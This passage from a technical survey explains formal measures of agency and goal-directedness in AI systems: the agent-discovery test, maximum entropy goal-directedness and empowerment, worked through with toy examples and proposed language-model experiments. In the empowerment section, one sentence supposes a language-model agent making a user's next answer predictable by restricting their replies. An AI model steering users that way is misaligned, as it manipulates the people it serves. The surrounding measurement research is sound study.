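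Under this answer, the modeller must still decide how long a run lasts. If the pressure in a pipe changes once an hour, it varies in day-long runs but is effectively a fixed rule in minute-long ones. With minute-long runs, a valve that responds to pressure would seem to be adapting to a changed rule. The second condition for a terminal edge rules the valve out, because it would keep turning with the pressure even if its position no longer affected the flow. Relabelling a variable is therefore not always enough to create an agent, but an experimenter may have to disconnect the valve to check whether it has.

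### Degrees of agency

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test only classifies something as an agent or not. A learner that adjusts after ten runs gets the same label as one that needs ten million. Dennett's view, which inspired the test, allows for degrees of agency.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes thermostats for the same reason as Kenton and colleagues, but grades the remaining systems. One example is a robotic gripper that changes its policy to recover some of the performance lost when a finger becomes less responsive to commands.

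Regret, the gap between a policy's expected utility and the best available, measures how well a system copes with a change, which is not quite the same as how far it adapts. This makes it an imperfect way to add degrees to the test. *Math for AI safety* uses regret to state the theorem about causal models. After the cheese moves, the hard-wired mouse has a regret of 0.40 and the coin-tosser 0.20, while the learner has none once it has relearned. Neither of the first two mice adapts at all, and the coin-tosser has lower regret only because it is never completely wrong.

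### The cost of a complete search

Algon, a reader who had found it laborious to work out causal graphs for agents, asked about running time. Zachary Kenton's quadratic estimate accounts for the number of pairs of variables but not for the settings of the other variables. Ten yes-or-no variables form 90 ordered pairs, each with 256 settings of the other eight. That makes up to 23,040 comparisons before any mechanisms are included.

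| Yes-or-no variables | Ordered pairs | Settings of the others | Most comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| 10 | 90 | 256 | 23,040 |
| 20 | 380 | 262,144 | 99,614,720 |

Adding a mechanism to each of the ten variables gives the last row, even if each mechanism has only two settings. Doubling the number of variables from 10 to 20 increases the number of comparisons more than 4,000-fold. It would only roughly quadruple if it depended on the number of pairs alone. At one comparison a second, the search would take about three years.

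The proof that the test works requires every deterministic rule, so two settings are also too few. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no parents has 16 such rules. The mouse example has only three ordinary variables, but it needs up to 2,752 comparisons even with only the deterministic rules. Each comparison involves estimating two probability distributions, and a learner may need many runs to adapt before anyone can measure its new policy.

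Kenton suggested merging variables into coarser ones when the test needs too many comparisons. Going from ten ordinary variables to five, each with a two-valued mechanism, would cut the maximum from 99.6 million comparisons to 23,040. Kenton expected a coarser graph still to show whether any agent was present, but not necessarily how many there were or which variables were decisions, and had no results to support this. The actor-critic example shows that merging variables can change the number of agents.

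Stronger assumptions can also reduce the number of interventions needed. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) reconstructs the causal graphs of simulated chain reactions by blocking objects one at a time. One or two interventions per object were enough to recover the exact graph in at least 95% of 100 random trials, even with substantial noise. But the method assumes the system is a chain reaction, and its graphs contain no mechanism variables.

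### Whether anyone has run the test

MacDermott and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice". Everitt comes close to conceding this in comments on the forum post, saying that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts such as influence, incentives and agency, and that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant. The paper itself presents the method more ambitiously, as the first algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data.

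No experiment published between 2023 and 2026 seems to have recovered a mechanised causal graph from data, whether from a simulation, a trained agent or a language model. Part of the difficulty affects causal discovery in general. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, note that researchers usually assume every variable has a well-defined intervention, an assumption that is "hard to defend in many applications". Agent discovery also needs a well-defined intervention on the rule that determines each variable.

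An earlier experiment, in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), studied agents using interventions and an ordinary causal graph. Two agents in a corridor always step in the same direction, and an analyst must work out which one leads and which imitates. Because observation alone can't settle this, the analyst forces one agent to step a certain way and checks whether the other follows. The analyst starts with equal confidence in the two explanations and updates on the result. This identifies which agent responds to the other, but not whether either would change its policy if the consequences were different.

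Jørgensen and colleagues come closest to running the test, with a simulation of five countries and 1,000 citizens. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution but suffer from the world total, and each country sets its pollution level by a vote. The researchers make some citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and train a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the preferences of whole countries. If a country behaves like a single agent, its translated preferences should predict how much it pollutes.

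| Voting method | Error when predicting no change | Error when countries are agents | Effect of treating countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.25 | 0.06 | Error falls by 95% |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.14 | Error falls by 89% |
| Random dictator | 4.65 | 5.08 | Error rises by 9% |

Under the first two methods, each country behaves much like one agent. Under the third, where one randomly chosen citizen decides, treating the country as an agent gives worse predictions than assuming no change. These results give numerical degrees of agency in a mechanised model. But Jørgensen and colleagues wrote the model and specified which mechanisms respond to which, so the simulation doesn't discover any agents. They describe it as a proof of concept.

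### What a test of a language-model agent would need

Language models remove one practical obstacle, because an experimenter can describe a change to them in words. They would suit the set-up in *Math for AI safety* well, since there the experimenter tells the agent which intervention is in force and the agent responds with a policy.

A language model could face a version of the mouse's problem. Suppose it assigns a job to server A or server B, a router passes the job on, and the job either finishes on time or doesn't. The router can follow the model's choice, reverse it, always use A or always use B. Jobs can finish on time only on A, only on B, on both or on neither. This makes 16 combinations of rules.

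Because the experimenters wrote the rules for the router and the servers, the only unknown mechanism arrows are those into the model's policy. The 16 combinations are enough to find and label them. Sampling 400 choices under each combination would estimate each probability to within about five percentage points, using a total of 6,400 choices. An experiment of this size is feasible, since Song and Zhu drew 4,096 samples from every state of their language-model agent.

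The model's choice affects the result in only 4 of the 16 combinations. In the other 12, the model has to behave the same way throughout to pass the test. A language model could easily fail to do this. Even if told that the router always uses B, it might pick A when only A works and B when only B works, because picking the working server seems sensible. As with the hungry mouse, Algorithm 1 would then remove the terminal label and the test would find no agent, no matter how well the model did in the four combinations where its choice affects the result.

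The announcements would have to be true, and the model would have to believe them. The experimenters could check this by showing the model a log of earlier jobs instead of describing the rules. If the two methods led to different choices, the model might be reacting to the wording. A model asked to finish jobs on time may adapt only because of that instruction. To look for a goal that nobody assigned, the experimenters would need to include another variable, such as delays to other users' jobs, and see whether the model responds to changes in the rule governing that variable.

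They would also have to decide in advance what counts as the policy. The model's weights stay the same when it reads an announcement. If the announcement is one of the model's observations, its policy is a fixed rule that maps texts to choices, and it is no more an agent than any other frozen policy. If the announcement is only a way to tell the model about a changed mechanism, the model adapts as a person does when told the same thing, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents on that basis. The objection about hand-labelled mechanisms would therefore affect the outcome of a real experiment.

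The server example would still be a toy environment, although it would contain a real model. If the agent worked through ordinary files and programs, the experimenters would not have written all the rules, so they would also have to test the arrows between other variables. These account for 361 of the 380 pairs in the 20-variable search.

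## Maximum entropy goal-directedness as a measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour

The agent-discovery test gives a yes-or-no answer, which can change when someone relabels a variable as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that comes in degrees and needs no such labels, and in 2024 they presented maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming it acts at random.

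The idea comes from Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky's chess example relies on similar reasoning, but its observer predicts the result of the game, whereas MEG scores predictions of the moves.

### Turning a goal into a prediction

MacDermott and colleagues derive a range of predictions from each goal, one for every level of success, because an observer can suppose that a mouse wants cheese without knowing how good the mouse is at getting it. If the supposition implied that the mouse never made mistakes, a single mistake would refute it.

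1. Find every expected utility that some policy could achieve. The mouse on ice, for example, can get cheese anywhere from 30% to 70% of the time.
2. For each of these values, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that its actions have the highest entropy given what the system observes. Together these policies form the maximum entropy policy set.
3. Pick the policy in the set that best predicts what the system actually does.
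4. Subtract the score that an observer would get by guessing at random.

The randomness in step 2 keeps the observer from adding assumptions that the goal doesn't imply. If a mouse only wants cheese, that goal implies nothing about how it moves its whiskers, so the observer should predict that every whisker movement is equally likely.

As a formula, for a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

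The maximum is over the policies π′ in the set, and the sum is over the system's decisions. Pa_D is what the system observes before decision D, and n_D is the number of options it has at D. The expectation E_π is an average over the system's actual behaviour.

When there is only one decision, the policies in the set all have the form

π′(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where s is the observation and the sum is over all the options d′. The number β is called the rationality parameter. At zero the policy is uniformly random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. A negative β favours the worst option.

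MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on a floor without ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where the cheese is before moving. It goes to the cheese in 80% of runs. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor has β = ln 2, which also gives the move to the cheese a probability of 80%. Its average log probability for the mouse's move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

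These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, and 0.19 nats is 0.28 bits. A mouse that goes to the cheese every time scores 0.69 nats, which is exactly 1 bit. (The 0.19 bits that the mouse on ice carries from its choice to its position is an unrelated number.)

An observer who has only a record of the system's behaviour can replace the expectation with an average over that record. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but fitting β to the same record biases the estimate slightly upward. After 20 runs, a mouse that chooses by coin toss would score about 0.04 bits on average instead of zero.

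### Three properties

Multiplying all the utilities by a nonzero number a and adding a constant b doesn't change MEG. The policies that achieve an expected utility of u on the old scale achieve au + b on the new one, so the policy set stays the same. Earlier work lacked this property. MEG adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. They often put a utility function directly into the formula above with β fixed at 1. For the mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average log probability is then −0.13 nats if cheese is worth 1 and −0.018 if it is worth 2, even though the mouse behaves the same way in both cases.

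The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither behaviour is likely to be an accident. They also suggest a signed version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random.

MEG is never negative, because the set always includes the uniformly random policy, which predicts exactly as well as a random guess. Its maximum is the sum of log n_D over all decisions, because no prediction can do better than assign probability 1 to what happens. Ten choices between left and right can therefore provide up to 10 bits of evidence, and larger problems can provide more. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one.

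Finally, MEG is zero for any utility that the system can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the set contains only the most random policy, and the goal doesn't help predict the system's behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues face a related problem in their causal models, where anything counts as a rational agent if its utility is constant. They exclude such cases by requiring an agent to change its behaviour in at least some circumstances, whereas MEG gives them a score of zero.

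### The hard-wired mouse on ice

The mouse on ice makes one choice between two options and sees nothing beforehand. Every probability of going right corresponds to some level of success at getting the cheese, so every possible policy is in the set. MEG therefore depends only on how predictable the mouse is. It is zero for the mouse that tosses a coin, 0.19 bits for a mouse that goes right three quarters of the time, and 1 bit for the hard-wired mouse.

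The hard-wired mouse gets this full bit whether the goal concerns its position or the cheese, no matter how often it slips. The table compares MEG with the bits of optimization measured against the coin-tosser.

| Chance that the position matches the choice | Bits of optimization at the position | Bits of optimization at the cheese | MEG for either, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
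| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the match is only 51%, going right improves the chance of cheese by less than two percentage points, but a mouse that cared enough about cheese would still go right every time. MEG therefore measures how much evidence of a goal the actions provide, not how much control they achieve. It falls to zero only when slipping makes the mouse's choice irrelevant.

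The sudden drop in the last row makes the score unreliable when the slip rate has to be estimated. Suppose the ice sends the mouse either way at random, and an experimenter tries each choice 1,000 times. The probability that both choices lead to the right square equally often is less than 2%. Otherwise, the calculation treats a small accidental difference as real, lets β grow without limit and gives the hard-wired mouse 1 bit instead of 0. Capping β would prevent this, but the score would again depend on the units of utility.

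### When nobody knows the goal

Someone might suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. They define MEG for a set of target variables T, written MEG_T(D), as the highest MEG over all utility functions that depend only on those variables. If T is whether the mouse gets cheese, the only possibilities are that the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care, and the first two always give the same score.

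Targets make it possible to ask what a mouse is directed towards. Here are the scores, in bits, for four mice that see the cheese before they move, on a floor without ice:

| Mouse | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

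The mouse that always goes right reaches the cheese only half the time, so the goal of getting cheese predicts its moves no better than chance. MEG can therefore distinguish a hard-wired mouse from a cheese-seeking one if the cheese moves between runs and the mouse can see where it is. On the ice, where the cheese is usually on the right and the mouse sees nothing, both mice have a MEG of 1 bit.

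The target variables can include ones that the system's decisions don't affect. For example, the behaviour of a system that follows instructions may look aimless unless the targets include the instruction, because different instructions lead to different results.

### What a distant goal implies about nearer ones

A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues connects MEG to distance. Suppose a set of variables S screens off T from the decisions D, meaning that once S is known, the decisions provide no further information about T. This is the usual situation when every path from D to T runs through S. The theorem states that

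MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

The proof translates any goal about T into a goal about S.

1. Take any utility function over T, and give each value s of S the average utility that follows from it: U_S(s) = Σ P(T = t | S = s) U_T(t).
2. Because S screens off T, the probabilities P(T = t | S = s) are the same whatever policy the system follows.
3. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, so both functions have the same maximum entropy policies.
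4. Every policy that could serve as a prediction for a goal about T is thus also available for a goal about S. Choosing the best predictor from a set that is at least as large can't lower the score.

The first step is the translation from Wentworth's dynamic-programming objection. This translation can fail in reverse, so the nearer score can be strictly higher. For example, if the hard-wired mouse also twitches its left whisker every time, it scores 2 bits for its position and whisker together but still 1 bit for the cheese.

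An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal before the distant outcome occurs. If a firm sets today's price to raise its year-end profit, the price must look at least as goal-directed towards the state of tomorrow's market as towards that profit. MacDermott and colleagues call such nearer targets pseudo-terminal goals, because they look just like goals the system pursues for their own sake.

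But the condition is demanding. Tomorrow's sales wouldn't satisfy it if the price also affected the firm's reputation and, through that, later profit. When the condition isn't met, the inequality can fail, as it does for the mouse that sees the cheese and always goes to it. That mouse scores 1 bit for the cheese and 0 for its position, although it can only reach the cheese through its position. Its position alone doesn't screen off the cheese, because the mouse wants to be on the left in some runs and on the right in others. If the target combines the mouse's position with the cheese's location, the condition holds and the score is 1 bit again.

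Like bits of optimization, then, MEG can't rise from one complete causal layer to the next, but noise doesn't necessarily reduce it. In the line of mice that copy one another, almost no optimization reaches the tenth mouse's position, yet the first mouse still has a full bit of MEG with respect to that position if it always goes right. A low MEG for a nearby layer rules out strong evidence of any goal beyond that layer, but a high MEG doesn't show that the system has a goal any further away. MEG therefore can't by itself identify the optimizers at a distance that Wentworth had in mind.

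### The algorithm

For a system that makes a series of decisions, the best predictor has to look ahead. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which the system sees the current state, acts, and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. They prove that there is exactly one maximum entropy policy for each level of success in such a process, and compute it by soft value iteration, working backwards from the last step n:

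Qₙ(d | s) = E[Uₙ | d, s]

Qₜ(d | s) = E[Uₜ + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Qₜ₊₁(d′ | s′)) | d, s].

Q is the value of taking action d in state s, and s′ is the next state. The second term replaces the value of the best next action with a smoothed version that allows for mistakes. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ).

To find β, the algorithm starts from a guess, computes the policy, and compares the expected utility of the real system with that of the predictor. The difference between them is the slope of the predictive score with respect to β, so the algorithm raises β if the real system does better and lowers it if the predictor does better. The score has only one peak, so this procedure always finds the best value. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, starting from zero with a step size of 1, β rises to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68 before settling at 0.69,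 which is ln 2. An optimal policy requires an infinite β, which the algorithm never reaches, but the score still approaches the right value.

If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search may not find the best solution, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

### Two experiments in CliffWorld

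MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on a laptop in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal square is worth 10 points, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. For the unknown-utility version, a network with one hidden layer of 256 units assigned a utility to each square.

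In one experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy mixed with random moves, whose frequency was set by a parameter ε ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. The scores below appear to be in nats, judging by the paper's other calculations.

| ε | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
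| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

As expected, any goal was less useful for predicting the agent's behaviour when the agent acted more randomly. In the other experiment, all the policies were optimal, but the goal varied in size from one to four squares along the top row and the last column, so larger goals were easier to reach.

| Length of the goal, in squares | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
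|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward roughly halved as the goal grew, though it rose a little with the last increase in size. Many policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. The score for an unknown utility stayed high because the optimal agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal consisting of only those squares predicted its moves better than the real goal did. MEG may therefore be higher for a goal other than the one that produced the behaviour.

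For a goal of one square, the unknown-utility score of 34.3 is lower than the known-utility score of 37.8. If the network can represent the real reward, the unknown-utility score should be at least as high, since the search could have found that reward. Even in a world with only 40 squares, the search evidently fell short of the best score by at least 3.5 nats.

The two tables also show that a little randomness can sharply lower the known-utility score. An optimal policy for the standard goal scores 37.8 nats, but a policy that is random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4. A likely reason is that the predictor assigns much lower probability to mistakes that lose more utility, whereas random moves are equally likely however much they lose. A few needless steps off the cliff then force β down everywhere, so the predictor assigns lower probability even to moves that the agent almost always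 gets right. An agent whose mistakes don't follow the predictor's pattern can therefore look much less goal-directed than it is.

### Limits of the measure

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that an observer must be able to run different policies in the environment to calculate MEG, because the result depends on what other policies would have achieved. The observer doesn't need a causal graph of the environment, but a log of past behaviour isn't enough. To score a deployed recommendation system, someone would have to expose real users to recommenders designed to act randomly or pursue a single goal, or else build a trustworthy simulation of those users.

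The computation may also be intractable when there are many variables. Soft value iteration goes through every state at every step, and a computer running a language model has too many states to list. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the values from samples. When the utility function is unknown, this gives an approximate lower bound on goal-directedness, so a low score could mean either that the system has no clear goal or that the search failed to find its goal.

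MEG also depends heavily on the choice of target variables. Every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, because some utility function values exactly those actions. Scoring a language model on the text it writes is therefore uninformative. A model that always answers a certain prompt with the same 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 scores about 1,660 bits, whether the answer is a careful plan or gibberish. An informative score would need targets in the world beyond the text, such as whether a program runs or a reader changes their mind. But if a system is strongly directed towards something that nobody included as a target, its score will be misleadingly low.

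MEG also measures behaviour only in the circumstances where someone observed it. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the environment. Conversely, the learner and the hard-wired mouse score the same on the ice because they differ only in what they would do if the cheese moved.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining MEG with the interventions of Kenton and colleagues, but leave this to future work. In the mouse example, the combination could distinguish the learner from the hard-wired mouse. Suppose the cheese is mostly on the right in half the runs and mostly on the left in the other half, and the mice have time to relearn after each change. If the same value of β is used to predict behaviour in both halves, the learner scores 1 bit per choice and the hard-wired mouse scores zero. This again requires an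 experimenter who can change the rules.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise more basic objections. They argue that in a grid without cheese, a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In both cases every policy has the same expected utility, so MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this for the missing cheese but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. This is true but not much of a defect, because a score of zero means only that the goal doesn't help predict the mouse's behaviour.

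Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. If these always occur together in the environment, MEG gives them all the same score. They also consider two mice that move at the same time, each watching the other. MEG can score one mouse if the other's policy is treated as a fixed part of the environment. But if the other mouse would change its policy in response to a new one, the calculation will be wrong about what the alternatives would have achieved. They conclude that such scores describe how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues claim little more than this, since they recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

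### Comparing goals with mechanical explanations

MEG compares a goal's predictions with those of random behaviour, which is a weak baseline. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had instead compared goals with mechanical explanations. Its observer starts with even odds that a system is an agent, which mostly takes the best action for some goal, or a device, which reacts to its input by a fixed rule. The observer then updates the odds by Bayes' rule as the system acts. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons, while a device reacted only to its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 900 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The triangle was still classified as an agent when it took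 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It was classified as almost certainly a device when it ran in circles or turned at each wall, and as a device with 92% probability when it made 100 random moves.

This comparison leads to a more cautious conclusion about the hard-wired mouse than MEG does. With one choice and nothing to observe, "it wants cheese" and "it goes right" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, and under the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 50% after any number of runs. The drawback is that the result depends on which goals and devices the observer considers and how likely the observer thinks each is beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability.

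### Uses of MEG since 2024

MacDermott and colleagues published their code, with a notebook for scoring policies in other small worlds. They also planned to apply MEG to a neural network's internals by letting the utility depend on its hidden states. Nobody seems to have published such a result, or a MEG score for any system larger than CliffWorld.

Later researchers who cite MEG have generally measured something else. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) considered the most rigorous definitions too hard to compute in realistic settings. They proposed measuring how many times more likely a policy is to come from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing a policy at random, and trained classifiers to estimate this ratio. They tested this on 10,000 random decision processes with 10 states each. They also tested a looser version on the language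 model LLaMA-2-7B, in which the classifiers only had to tell whether fine-tuning had used feedback on every token or on just a few. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a model does with what its abilities would allow, which requires a different formula.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closest to a setting where MEG would be practical for a language model. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moves through fully visible grids of between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares. They compare its moves with the optimal policy and do not report MEG. But the largest grid has only 225 squares, few enough for soft value iteration, and they recorded 10 attempts at each grid. Computing MEG for reaching the goal square would need little more than those records and the rules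 of the grid. The result would apply to a trained language model's policy, though only in a toy environment.

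## Empowerment, the information actions carry to later states, measured in language-model agents

Empowerment doesn't require a goal, unlike MEG, which needs a goal to test or a search for one. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) defined it in *Empowerment* as the most information an agent's actions could carry to what it later senses. They wanted one quantity behind the different things that animals and people pursue. Sugar lets a bacterium live long enough to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players realised how much it helps to have many moves available.

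Counting moves is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the path from an agent's actions to its sensors as a communication channel, like a noisy telephone line. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max I(A; S).

A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and the maximum is over all probability distributions of A. If the action sequence fully determines S, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different values S can take. For example, a mouse that takes ten steps along a corridor, each left or right, can finish on any of 11 squares, which gives log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

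The mouse on ice has two options, and the result of each is uncertain. Its actions carry the most information when it chooses each direction half the time, so its empowerment equals the coin-tosser's mutual information, 0.19 bits for the position and 0.12 for the cheese. Empowerment depends on the floor rather than on how the mouse chooses, so it is the same for the hard-wired mouse, the learner and the coin-tosser. It would also stay the same if the ice sent the mouse the wrong way three quarters of the time, because going left would then be an equally good way to end up on the right.

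Empowerment counts influence whether or not it is useful. Klyubin and colleagues imagine evolution favouring empowerment in a place without light, where animals would gradually lose their eyes. But an animal that could produce a flash and see it would keep both its eyes and the ability to flash, even if the flash achieved nothing.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Effective empowerment replaces the best possible mix of actions with the mix that the agent actually uses. For the mouse on ice, it depends on how often the mouse goes right:

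| Chance of going right | Bits carried to the position | Bits carried to the cheese | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

As the mouse goes right more reliably, it gets more cheese and its choice carries less information. MEG rises at the same time, reaching one bit when the mouse is hard-wired to go right.

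Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the two quantities potential and actual empowerment. They illustrate the difference with a footballer who has the ball in front of an open goal. The player could send the ball almost anywhere but has only one real option if they want to score.

Wilson and colleagues give the example of a small maze in which a simulated agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. Cheese is placed on one side at random, and the other side gives an electric shock. An agent that enters either side has to stay there. The cue reveals which side has the cheese. Before the agent has seen it, going left and going right have the same expected results, so they count as one action and potential empowerment is 1 bit. After the cue, the three actions have three different results, which gives 1.58 bits. Once the agent enters either side, potential empowerment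 falls to zero. But an agent whose goal is to reach the cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout. Wilson and colleagues therefore use potential empowerment to measure agency.

Their figures also depend on what counts as an observation. In a widely used software version of the maze, the agent observes its position as well as the cheese or shock. Going left and going right therefore produce different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

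### Predictability is not influence

A system's future can be easy to predict without the system having any influence over it. Let S be the state before an action, A the action and S′ the state afterwards. The information that S and A together give about S′ has two parts:

I(S,A; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(A; S′ | S).

The first part is what the old state predicts by itself. The second is what the action adds once the old state is known, and effective empowerment is an average of this second part. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) call the two parts passive predictability and the agent's active contribution. They divide the shared information by the total entropy of the variables, a ratio that can't exceed 0.5 outside quantum physics. A double pendulum takes no actions, so it has only the first part, and its ratio is about 0.48.

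"Passive" is a misleading name when an agent reacts reliably to what it sees. Suppose a mouse on a dry floor sees the cheese and always goes to it. Someone who knows where the cheese is can predict the mouse's final position without watching it choose. The whole bit therefore belongs to the first part, even though the mouse got there by its own efforts. The second part includes only behaviour that the recorded state does not predict.

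Hafez and colleagues also applied their ratio to 4,574 turns of conversation between Llama 3.1 8B and three other language models. They treated the conversation so far as S, Llama's reply as A and the other model's next message as S′, and calculated entropies from token frequencies. The ratio changed noticeably when they inserted contradictions, sudden changes of topic or irrelevant remarks. This experiment goes beyond a toy environment, but the quantities they list for the conversations do not include I(A; S′ | S). They conclude that the replies influence what comes next, but do not estimate by how much.

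### Hidden common causes

Mutual information can also be high where there is no influence. Suppose a gust of wind always decides which square the mouse ends up in, and the mouse feels the wind coming and steps the same way. Its choice and position match in every run, so if nobody records the wind, the choice appears to carry a full bit to the position. But an experimenter who forced the mouse to step left would find that the step made no difference to where it ended up.

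Adding the wind to the recorded state would move the bit from the second part of the split to the first. In practice, nobody can be sure they have recorded every common cause. Klyubin and colleagues avoid the problem by defining empowerment for an agent that chooses its actions without regard to the state of the world. They note that mutual information is symmetric and so does not indicate direction, whereas capacity is defined assuming complete control over the input.

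Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, base a more general measure on interventions. It replaces the probability of an outcome after observing an action with its probability after setting the action:

flow(A → B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b | do(a)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b | do(a′)) ].

The information flow from choice to position is zero in the wind and 0.19 bits for the coin-tosser on ice. Empowerment is the maximum of this flow over all action distributions p(a).

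*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that this measure and several others conflict with natural requirements even in graphs of three variables or fewer. It proposes cutting an arrow, feeding independent random values into the cut end, and calculating the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the cut. If the random values follow the usual distribution of the mouse's choices, the result for the single arrow from choice to position is again the mutual information. Intervening rules out false influence, but the hard-wired mouse still scores zero because its choice never varies.

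### Knowledge without control and control without knowledge

Someone might expect an agent that understands its surroundings well to have a lot of influence over them. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that the two can come apart completely. Csaky's models include the "bridge interfaces" between an agent and the world, such as sensors, tools and permissions. Three simple constructions are enough:

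- A screen displays a secret number and the agent's actions do nothing. The agent has perfect knowledge and zero empowerment.
- The secret stays hidden, but the agent can set m switches that have nothing to do with it. The agent has m bits of empowerment and no knowledge of the secret.
- The agent replaces the number with zero and remembers doing so. It can now predict the number perfectly without ever having known what it was.

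In a practical counterpart to the third case, a language-model agent can make a user's next answer predictable by allowing only a narrow range of replies, without finding out what the user wants.

Csaky also modeled an agent that maximizes empowerment in a setting with a 4-bit secret and an unrelated 8-bit variable that it can set. The agent controls the unrelated variable because 8 bits is more than 4, and then guesses the secret correctly one time in 16. With an alternative objective that penalizes control over irrelevant variables, the agent inspects the secret and gets it right every time. These results were calculated exactly from a hand-written model, and the alternative objective requires someone to specify which variable matters.

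### Estimating influence from text

The computation needed for exact empowerment grows quickly with the number of steps ahead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, calculated it for an agent with five possible moves on a 5-by-5 grid, looking five steps ahead, which meant considering 3,125 sequences of moves. They did not try ten steps, which would have meant considering nearly 10 million sequences.

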